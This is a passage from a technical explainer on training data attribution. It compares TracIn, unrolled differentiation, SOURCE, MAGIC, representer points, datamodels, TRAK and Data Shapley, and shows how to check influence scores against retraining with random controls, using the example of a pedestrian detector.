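Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, does not need the Hessian or require training to have converged. Its ideal form assumes that each training step uses one example. The score of example $z$ is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that use $z$. The scores of all the examples therefore add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training.

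Recording this directly would mean knowing every query before training begins. TracIn therefore approximates each fall. A step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, so the query's loss falls by about $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, learning from $z$ helps the query. In practice developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and add up the products over $k$ of them:

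$$\text{TracIn}(z, \text{query}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla L(\text{query}, \theta_{t_i})$$

A positive score marks a helpful example, as elsewhere in this account.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption of one example per step unrealistic, because real training averages the gradients of a batch. Garima and colleagues handle this by giving each example in a batch its own share of the step. Using only some checkpoints is another approximation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says may cause inaccuracy.

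TracIn scores also depend on the choice of checkpoints. Garima and colleagues advise taking them from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates early in training and the gradients after convergence are too small to add much. In their image experiments, different checkpoints also brought out different classes, probably because the network learns some classes before others. A team that keeps only the final parameters therefore loses much of TracIn's usefulness.

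Gradients take up a lot of space. The last layer of a ResNet-50 image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs has about two million weights, so storing that layer's gradient for every photograph would take over 10 terabytes per checkpoint. Garima and colleagues compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers, which reduces this to about 7.5 gigabytes. Random projection is one general way to compress gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix and, with high probability, roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Once the compressed gradients are indexed, finding the most influential examples takes little more than a nearest-neighbour lookup.

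TracIn also scores near-duplicates differently from leave-one-out retraining, which gives each of them a score near zero. TracIn credits all of them, because the query's loss fell when training used each one. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for finding a batch of similar faulty video frames. But deleting an image with a high TracIn score would not necessarily change the model.

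### Differentiating through the training run

TracIn measures the immediate effect of a training step and does not account for how later steps change that effect. If an early batch of badly labelled images makes the detector worse and thousands of good images later reverse the damage, TracIn still gives the bad images their full score.

Methods based on unrolling follow the effect to the end of training. If something displaces the parameters by a small amount $\delta$, the next gradient changes by $H\delta$, so after one more step of size $\eta$ the displacement is $(I - \eta H)\delta$. Repeating this for every later step gives the displacement that survives. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, write the resulting estimate for an example used at step $t$ of $T$ as

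$$\eta_t \, \nabla L(\text{query}, \theta_T)^{\top} \left[ \prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_s H_s) \right] \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

An influence function is in effect an unrolled calculation for a very long run in which gradients and curvature stay constant. In the five-number example, with a step size of 0.1 and the gradients fixed at their final values, leaving out the 10 displaces the mean by −0.16 at each step. Since the curvature is 1, every later step shrinks an existing displacement by a tenth. Over a long run, what remains of these displacements adds up to −0.16 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1.6, the same shift that the influence function gave.

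Unrolling can account for ways in which real training runs differ from the assumptions behind influence functions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) gives the example of a model trained on one dataset and then on another, as when developers adapt a general image model to road scenes. An influence function calculated on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although the later training may have overwritten part of what the model learnt earlier. Unrolling treats the two stages separately, but full unrolling needs the parameters from every training step.

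SOURCE, the method Bae and colleagues propose, reduces this to a handful of checkpoints, six in their experiments. It divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each one. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE assumes the two are independent. SOURCE then uses EK-FAC to evaluate a formula for each segment that is much like an influence function.

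MAGIC instead differentiates through the whole training run without these approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom give every training example a weight, initially 1, and treat the query's loss as a function of these weights. An algorithm called REPLAY works backwards through the training steps to find the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The influence score is this derivative with its sign reversed. One backward pass covers every training example but only one query, so 40 separate queries need 40 passes, unless the team combines their losses into one number and accepts the drawbacks of averaging.

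MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, but it still extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in an example's weight to the example's complete removal. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double its effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, though developers can often modify them to be. The run must also be repeatable, with fixed starting parameters and data order. MAGIC therefore suits teams that plan for it before training better than teams that want to examine an existing model.

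The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, causes a further mismatch. Most methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, but developers now train most large models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately, so leaving out an example also changes how the optimiser treats later ones. Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence tracks the effect of leaving out an example through both these averages and the parameters, and it agreed better with retraining in all four of their test settings. To use it, a team must have kept the checkpoints, the batch order and the learning rates.

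### Representer points

Another approach is to decompose the model's output. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) does this using the last layer of a classifier. This layer multiplies a list of features $f$ from the layers below by weights to give each class a score, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. Training includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights in this layer.

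Where training has settled, the pull of the data on these weights exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Rearranging this balance shows that the weights are a sum of training features, so the score of class $j$ for a query is a sum over the training examples:

$$\text{score}_j(\text{query}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \, f_i \cdot f_{\text{query}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n} \frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial \, \text{score}_j(z_i)}$$

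A training example contributes a lot if its features resemble the query's and the model has not fitted it well. With the usual loss for classifiers, if the model gives a training example of a pedestrian a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian, the example's $\alpha$ is proportional to 0.4. At a probability of 0.99, $\alpha$ is proportional to 0.01, so an equally similar example contributes a fortieth as much.

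The contributions explain a class score, not the loss, so their sign alone doesn't show whether an example helps or harms the prediction. An example that raises the score for "no pedestrian" is helpful if the road is empty but harmful if someone is there. The contributions also don't measure the effect of removing an example, because removing one would change the $\alpha$ of all the others.

With this method, Yeh and colleagues processed a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10 in under a minute. But the balance has to hold exactly, which it seldom does in an existing model, so they refit the last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original model's outputs. In this variant, $\alpha$ depends on the gap between the refit model's outputs and the original's. The training labels affect $\alpha$ only through the original model, so the variant is a doubtful choice for finding wrong labels.

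### Datamodels and TRAK

If retraining once for each example is too noisy, one can retrain on many random subsets and work out the effect of each example statistically. This is the idea of a datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues train many models, each on a random half of the training set, and record each model's margin on the query. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from a list of which examples were present:

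$$\text{predicted margin}(S') = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much including example $i$ adds to the margin for the correct class, so a positive weight indicates a helpful example. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero, which fits the expectation that each prediction depends on relatively few examples.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the training set. Their eight-processor machine could train 40,000 models a day, so this takes about a week. The same models can be used for every query, so tracing 10,000 predictions takes little more computation than tracing one. The resulting scores describe the training procedure on average and don't capture the peculiarities of the one model that a manufacturer has installed.

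Subset size affects which examples appear influential. If any one of ten near-identical photographs is enough to teach the model a certain sign, each makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which happens in about 0.2% of random halves but 39% of random tenths. Smaller subsets therefore reveal the influence of larger groups of duplicates, although the models trained on them are less like the model in use. Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million more models on tenths of CIFAR-10.

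Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, set out to predict the results of such retraining from a handful of models. TRAK has five steps:

1. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. Each example's gradient then plays the role of its input, and the network becomes a logistic regression, for which a good removal formula has long existed.
2. It compresses the gradients by random projection.
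3. It applies a simplified version of the removal formula to the compressed gradients.
4. It repeats this for several models trained on random subsets and averages the results, to smooth out the effect of the random seed.
5. It sets small scores to zero, because most examples have little to do with any one prediction.

For a single model, the third step gives example $i$ the score

$$\phi(\text{query})^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

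where $\phi$ is a compressed gradient, $\Phi$ the table of all the training gradients and $p_i$ the probability the model gives to example $i$'s correct label. This closely resembles an influence function. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian, but it is small enough to invert because its size depends on the compressed gradient. The full removal formula also corrects for leverage, and Park and colleagues left that correction out after finding that it made little difference. The quantity they trace is the logarithm of the odds of the correct class. Against datamodels of similar accuracy, TRAK needed on average less than a hundredth of the computation.

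### Data Shapley

Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in random order, retraining after each addition and crediting each example with the improvement when it arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

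$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \right]$$

Here $D$ is the whole training set and $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$, usually measured on held-out examples.

Shapley values can differ from leave-one-out influence when two training images are identical. Suppose the model succeeds if it is trained on at least one of them and fails otherwise. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out influence of zero. In a random order, each is equally likely to be added first and get all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Shapley values always add up to the total improvement, which is useful when dividing payment among data suppliers.

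The Shapley value is less useful for repairing a model. If two duplicate images each have a value of one half, deleting only one of them will change nothing. The value also takes a lot of computation, since the formula involves every possible subset of the training data. Without shortcuts, even estimating it from 100 random orders of 1,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs. A recent variant, In-Run Data Shapley, avoids retraining by dividing credit among examples within a single training run.

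### Choosing a method

The table lists what each method needs and costs. "Gradients" means the ability to calculate a separate gradient for each training example.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Question it answers | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | One retraining run per example, with several seeds for neural networks | $n$ or more training runs | What changes if this example is missing? | The model trains in seconds, or only a few suspects need testing |
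| Influence function | Final parameters, gradients, approximate curvature | One inverse-Hessian product per query and one gradient per example | What would removal do, if training had reached a minimum? | Only the final model is available and it is close to converged |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints, gradients | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | How much did training on this example lower the query's loss? | A quick first ranking, especially with many near-duplicates |
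| SOURCE | About six checkpoints, gradients, curvature for each segment | Several times that of an influence function | What would removal do on average, given how training went? | Training stopped early or had several stages |
| MAGIC | A repeatable, smooth training run | A backward pass through the whole run for each query | How would this particular model have turned out? | Investigating one model whose developers planned for it |
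| Representer points | Last-layer features, a refitted last layer | Minutes | Which examples make up this class score? | Fast lookups for a classifier |
| Datamodels | Retraining on many random subsets, no gradients | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs, shared by all queries | What does this example add on average across random subsets? | Training is very cheap and there are many queries |
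| TRAK | A handful of models, gradients | A few training runs and one gradient per example for each model | Roughly the same as datamodels | Retraining a few times is affordable, but not thousands of times |
| Data Shapley | Retraining on many subsets, no gradients | Thousands of training runs or more | What share of the performance does this example deserve? | Valuing data sources |

For the missed pedestrians, the choice of method depends largely on what the developers saved. If they kept only the final parameters, an influence function with EK-FAC is the natural option, and they can compute the curvature once and reuse it for all 40 events in the sample. If they saved checkpoints from the whole run, SOURCE requires fewer assumptions about convergence, and TracIn can produce a first ranking with little computation. If the detector trains quickly enough to repeat ten or twenty times, TRAK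 gives results that depend less on one random seed, which matters because the developers will train the repaired detector in a new run.

Whichever method the team uses, retraining without the suspected images is the direct test of their influence. This is practical once the scores have narrowed the candidates from the whole training set to perhaps one or two groups of images. A team that expects to investigate failures should save checkpoints, seeds, batch order and learning rates from the start, because saving them takes few resources and the team can't reliably recover them after training.

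### Software

Several libraries implement these methods. The newest is dattri-LLM, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, built for large language models. It supports TracIn, influence functions with EK-FAC and AdamW-influence, among others, and can collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to the training loop. Liu and colleagues benchmarked it in 2026 against three other libraries for large models:

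- **Kronfluence** specialises in influence functions with Kronecker-factored curvature, including EK-FAC.
- **LogIX** captures compressed gradients during training.
- **Bergson** stores full or compressed gradients and works with the widely used Hugging Face training tools.

dattri-LLM's developers report that it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor, though developers' tests of their own software deserve some caution. For smaller models, such as most image classifiers, they list the general-purpose libraries dattri, pyDVL, OpenDataVal and Influenciae. Of these, dattri also handles models with billions of parameters on a single processor. A library included in a 2026 comparison was still in use then, but its faults may not be fixed in future, so a team should check the date of its latest release before relying on it.

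Libraries also differ in the sign and scale of their scores, and a reversed sign would lead a team to delete its most helpful images. A team can check both with the five-number example. With damping off, an influence function should return −4.8 for the 10. A result of −24 means the library leaves out the factor $1/n$, and +24 means it also reports the effect of adding weight instead of removing it.

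## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

A library that passes the five-number test calculates its formula correctly, but the formula may still predict poorly how a real detector would change after retraining, because it relies on assumptions that don't hold for deep networks. Every influence method will rank the training images of any model, and it is hard to tell a worthless ranking from a good one by looking at it. Researchers have compared the scores with actual retraining, mostly on small image classifiers, and their results range from near-perfect agreement to none.

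### What the influence function assumes

The derivation of the influence function assumed that the training loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that removing an example changes the model only slightly. Logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights, nearly meets these conditions when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

When the loss has a single minimum, retraining ends in the same place wherever it starts. A deep network has many sets of parameters that fit the data about equally well, so retraining from scratch may end far from the current ones, whereas the formula estimates only a small change in the parameters. Negative curvature at the current parameters can also be a problem. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report that the most negative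 curvature in their image network was about −5, while their regularisation, which adds curvature as damping does, was of the order of 0.0001. Enough damping to cancel a curvature of −5 would be much larger than most of the real curvature, which tends to be close to zero.

Training often stops before the training loss reaches a minimum. Koh and Liang trained a small neural network for 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If someone continues training such a model without one image, the model changes partly because the image is missing and partly because it has trained for longer.

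The assumption of a small change may fail even when only one image out of 50,000 is removed, because a small difference early in a deep network's training can grow with every later step. Removing a whole recording session is a large change from the start.

### The match on MNIST and the fragility result

Most comparisons report a correlation between the estimated and the actual changes in loss. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures only how well the two rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the estimates don't help predict the actual changes. Neither measures whether the estimates are the right size, because halving all of them leaves both correlations the same.

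Koh and Liang tested their influence estimates on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They chose a misclassified test digit and retrained the model without each of the 500 training digits with the largest estimated influence on it, one at a time. For logistic regression, the estimated and actual changes matched closely. They then tested a convolutional network, the usual kind of image model, with only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST data. For the 100 most influential digits, the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86. To save time, they retrained this network for 30,000 steps from its finished parameters instead of from scratch. This probably makes the formula look more accurate, since it starts from the same parameters.

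Basu, Pope and Feizi extended the comparison to larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They began with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, for which they could calculate the full Hessian. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 for a tiny network trained with weight decay, but only 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

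For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they chose two test images per network, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They retrained the network without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, again starting from the trained parameters. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks with weight decay, ordered roughly from the smallest to the deepest.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
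|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The general decline is clear, but the individual figures are rough. Each comes from one test image and 40 training images, and two unrelated rankings of 40 images have a correlation above 0.31 or below −0.31 about one time in twenty. The correlation also depends heavily on the test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 across test digits for the small network on MNIST. Weight decay does not reliably raise the correlation, which for VGG13 on CIFAR-10 was 0.73 without it and 0.63 with it.

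They also found that, in the small MNIST network, the estimates were much more accurate for the most influential digits than for digits lower in the ranking. This is better news for debugging, because engineers mostly inspect the top of the list.

On ImageNet, the correlations for two random test photographs were below 0.15, but the retraining was itself unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes on all the photographs, the loss on one of the test photographs fell by 0.679. A shift that large can hide the effect of a single photograph among 1.2 million, so they suggest measuring the influence of groups of photographs instead.

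### A different target from leave-one-out retraining

A low correlation with retraining could mean that the formula is inaccurate or that retraining is the wrong comparison. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. They started with full retraining and moved step by step towards the influence estimate:

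1. Start from the finished parameters instead of the original starting point.
2. Add a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters, which is what damping amounts to.
3. Replace the training loss with one for which the finished parameters are already optimal, so that unfinished training has no effect.
4. Replace the curved response to the removal with a straight line.
5. Calculate the inverse-Hessian product approximately.

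In neural networks, the first three steps produced most of the mismatch. The last two, which are the true approximation errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The influence function therefore comes close to the result of step 3, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. Its parameters solve

$$\arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \hat{\theta}) - \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \hat{\theta} \rVert^2$$

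Here $D_i$ measures how much the new output on training example $i$ differs from the current model's output. For the usual losses, this is like training the model on its own predictions instead of the labels. The middle term favors a higher loss on the removed example $z$, and the last term is the damping penalty. The objective is therefore to make the model worse on $z$ while changing it as little as possible elsewhere.

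An experiment on MNIST removed random training images one at a time and used Spearman correlation to compare the influence estimates with three versions of the "true" effect of each removal.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continued training from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
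| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals for each network, correlations of up to about 0.45 in either direction could easily arise by chance. Even so, the first column gives no sign that the scores predict the results of retraining from scratch. The scores might have been more accurate for the most influential images, which random removals seldom include.

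Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate for this other target, and that the target is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. Later work has largely accepted this. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the explanation, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for that target. The formula is exact for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but LeNet's 0.52 shows that it can be inaccurate when the example is removed completely.

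A safety team can reasonably use the proximal response to ask which images the existing detector depends on. But a repair involves retraining the detector, and scores that match the proximal response well cannot support a claim that the retrained detector will miss fewer people.

### Depth, drift and fading influence

It is doubtful that depth itself causes the problem. Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five sources of mismatch. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer, which is easier than retraining the whole network, and the lack of a significant result does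 not prove that width and depth have no effect.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation between influence estimates and retraining results only for a small fully connected network. Their reply therefore weakens the claim about depth but doesn't show that influence functions work for large networks. They suspect that the validation procedure is at fault. When they continued training the MNIST network without one example, its test loss rose sharply, which suggests that the network had left its old minimum. They also show that a correlation of 0.85 can come from estimates that match retraining closely or from estimates that deviate widely, so it is worth plotting the estimates against the retraining results as well.

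Schioppa and colleagues offer a theory of this drift. They examine five assumptions that influence methods make:

| Assumption | What they conclude |
|---|---|
| The loss is convex, so each choice of weights leads to one model | Not essential: a nearby solution exists without it, though retraining may not reach it |
| The Hessian has no flat directions | Calculating influence only in the most strongly curved directions avoids the problem |
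| The path of training doesn't matter | It does, and methods can follow it |
| The effects of separate training steps simply add up, as in TracIn | They do not, and a correction term can account for this |
| The final parameters change in proportion to the change in weight | This fails as training continues |

The last assumption is the one they cannot repair. Change an example's weight by $\epsilon$ and train for $T$ steps with step sizes $\eta_s$. The distance between the old and new parameters then has the upper bound

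$$C\epsilon \sum_{s<T} \eta_s \left( 1 + \exp\Big( 2A \sum_{s<T} \eta_s \Big) \right)$$

where $C$ limits how much the new weight alters each gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient change between nearby parameters. An upper bound can be far too pessimistic. But when they gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training, the two sets of parameters did separate exponentially.

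Schioppa and colleagues tested influence scores by reducing the weight of one training example at a time and continuing training with the batches in the same order. After each step, they calculated the correlation between the scores and the actual changes, using 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For BERT, a language model adapted to classify film reviews, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon hovered around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it peaked lower and also faded. They conclude that influence scores predict the effect of a short period of further training, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test.

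They then used the scores to try to correct wrong predictions. For each one, they took the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and trained the model for up to 50 more steps. As a control, they relabelled random examples from the same class. For BERT, relabelling the influential examples corrected far more predictions than the control did. For the ResNet, the success rate was only 2% higher. Because both datasets are mostly clean, relabelling usually replaced a correct label with a wrong one, so the experiment shows that the examples influence the prediction, but not that they are faulty.

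### Groups of examples

The suspected cause of a detector's fault is often a whole batch of images. Adding up the scores of the individual images gives an estimate of the batch's effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the accuracy of such estimates in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, spam and MNIST. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups were random, while others shared a feature value or had similar gradients, which should make the estimates as inaccurate as possible.

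The estimates still ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations from 0.89 to 0.99, but their sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small. As in the five-number example, the estimates ignore the curvature lost when data is removed, and removing a whole group loses more of it. For a group of identical examples, the correction from regression still works approximately if the estimated effect on the model's output is divided by one minus the group's combined leverage. If one batch has an estimated effect of 3.0 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has an estimated effect of 2.0 and a leverage of 0.6, their actual effects are about 3.3 and 5.0, so the estimates rank them in the wrong order. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which even the sign of the estimates was wrong. They could not explain why the ranking held up so well on real data.

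When the query was the loss on a test example, however, the estimates were reliably too small only for helpful groups. A team debugging a model by looking for harmful groups cannot treat the estimate as a minimum, because the actual improvement may be smaller, as it was in the five-number example.

Naturally occurring groups gave similar results. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by many paid contributors, the estimated and actual effects of removing each contributor's work had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre. These results are all for logistic regression, and Koh and colleagues leave neural networks as an open question. Bae and colleagues found that in a small network, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more data.

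### The linear datamodelling score

Recent work has mostly replaced single removals with a test on many random subsets, the linear datamodelling score. To calculate it for one query, one does the following:

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, for example by leaving out a random 1% each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query, $L_j$.
3. Predict the order of these losses by adding up the influence scores of the examples missing from each subset.
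4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded losses.

$$\text{LDS} = \text{Spearman}\left( \Big\{ \sum_{i \notin S_j} \text{score}_i \Big\}_{j=1}^{m}, \; \{ L_j \}_{j=1}^{m} \right)$$

A subset that lacks many helpful examples has a high sum, and the model trained on it should have a high loss. Researchers usually report the average over many queries. The invented example below has five subsets.

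| Subset | Sum of the missing examples' scores | Rank | Actual loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | 5 | 0.95 | 5 |
| B | +0.10 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 |
| C | −0.05 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| D | −0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| E | −0.40 | 1 | 0.45 | 2 |

Four ranks are each off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the score is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. A real test needs far more subsets.

Random seeds limit how high the score can go. If the seed causes as much variation in the loss as the choice of subset does, even perfect predictions reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Averaging four seeds per subset raises this to about 0.89. A low score may therefore reflect noisy retraining as much as a bad method. A high score can hide failure on the query a team cares about, because it is an average over queries. It also may not apply to repairs, because it is measured on random removals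 and a repair removes a targeted group.

MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run, has the best reported results. Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training images (about 500). MAGIC's linear datamodelling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Its predictions were also about the right size, while theirs were not.

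Part of this success comes from fixing the seed, because the older methods score lower on the test for missing the quirks of one training run. But the result shows that a straight-line estimate can stay accurate over a complete training run if the training routine is smooth. The pessimistic conclusion of Schioppa and colleagues, who studied ordinary training routines, therefore applies less widely.

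The straight-line approximation can be wrong for groups of similar examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that MAGIC calculates its derivative once, with all the data included, and uses it to predict the effect of removing any subset. The predicted effect of removing a group is therefore always the sum of the predicted effects of removing each member. If the data included a thousand near-identical stop signs, each would get a tiny score, and the sum could greatly underestimate the effect of removing them all. An accuracy of 0.96 on random images does not guarantee accurate predictions for such a group.

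### Errors that depend on the training settings

The 2026 study by Deng and colleagues measures the sources of error in methods that follow the training run. Part of the error comes from the optimiser mismatch that AdamW-influence corrects, and most of the rest comes from the straight-line approximation. Rounding and other hardware effects are small by comparison.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a large difference to how well the scores matched the results of retraining. The figures below are Spearman correlations between the two on MNIST, for models trained with AdamW.

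| Learning rate | Small fully connected network: AdamW-influence | Same network: plain gradient descent assumed | Convolutional network: AdamW-influence | Same network: plain gradient descent assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

At the highest learning rate, even the corrected method barely works. This fits the theory of exponential drift, in which the sum of the learning rates controls how far the models separate. For the same reason, the scores are better for examples used near the end of training, when fewer steps remain. A team can't lower the learning rate to get better scores, since that would produce a different detector. But Deng and colleagues derive a formula that estimates each example's error from the original run, without retraining. Its estimates had a correlation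 of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so they could help a team decide which scores to distrust.

The comparison tests an easier prediction than a repair requires, because it leaves an image out of only one training step. A network that passes through its data 50 times uses each image in 50 steps, so these correlations don't show how well the scores would predict the effect of removing an image altogether.

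### Retraining with a random control

None of these figures transfers to a new detector, because accuracy varies with the network, the query and the training settings. The team has to run its own check. For the missed pedestrians, it might work as follows:

1. Fix the query, the number of images to remove and the seeds in advance, and record them in the plan.
2. Make one version of the training data without the 200 images scored as most harmful, and another without 200 random images.
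3. Train each version, and the full data, with the same five or more seeds. Draw a new random 200 for each seed.
4. Measure the average loss on the query for every model.
5. Compare the difference between the versions with the variation between seeds.

The random control is needed because any removal leaves less data to learn from. A control should also resemble the suspect images. If most of the top 200 are evening scenes, removing them changes the balance between day and evening, even if their labels are correct. A second control, which removes 200 random evening scenes, separates the effect of that change from the effect of bad labels. Schioppa and colleagues used a same-class control in much the same way. Giving the removed images a weight of zero instead of deleting the files also helps, because it keeps the other images in the same batches and reduces the differences between runs.

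Suppose the scores of the 200 images add up to a predicted fall of 0.11 in the query's loss, and the results are these (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Without 200 random images | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Without the 200 top-scored images | 1.24 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

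Removing the top-scored images lowers the loss by 0.26 compared with the control. With the full data, the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma = 0.07$. For $r$ seeds per version, the difference between two means has a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/r}$, which here is 0.044. The fall is about six times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The top-scored images do affect the loss, although the predicted effect was less than half the real one.

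This check needs to remove examples in groups because measuring the effect of removing just one can take many training runs. In the earlier example, removing a single image changed the loss by 0.02, while changing the random seed changed it by 0.1. By the same formula, reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 200 training runs with the image and 200 without it.

The team should also measure the loss on missed pedestrians that it did not use to calculate the scores. If the loss decreases only for the original 40 events, the scores are valid for those events, but the images probably don't explain the wider failure.

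Fifteen training runs may be too many for a large detector. A test that needs less compute is to continue training the finished model for a short time without the suspect examples. This test also needs a control in which training continues for the same length of time on all the data, because extra training alone can change the loss, as it did on ImageNet. The test shows only short-term influence on the existing model, and the team should describe it that way.

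### When to stop and when to keep reviewing

The result of the check determines what the team may do with the scores.

| Result | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The top-scored images have no more effect than random ones, and the uncertainty is small | Stop treating these images as the cause, and do not delete them |
| The loss rises after removing "harmful" images | Check the sign with the five-number test, and discard the scores if the sign is right |
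| The uncertainty is too large to tell | Add seeds or remove a larger group before drawing any conclusion |
| The effect clearly exceeds the control but differs in size from the prediction | Use the ranking, and report only the measured effect |
| Retraining shows no effect, but inspectors find more faults among the top-scored images than among random ones | Use the scores only to choose which images people review |

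If removing the 200 images has no effect, the team should rule out near-duplicates before stopping. If the images come from a session with 5,000 similar frames, the remaining frames may preserve the fault. The team can test this by repeating the check with the whole session removed. If there is still no effect, inspecting the same list further will probably turn up only coincidences, and the team needs another method or another explanation, such as missing data.

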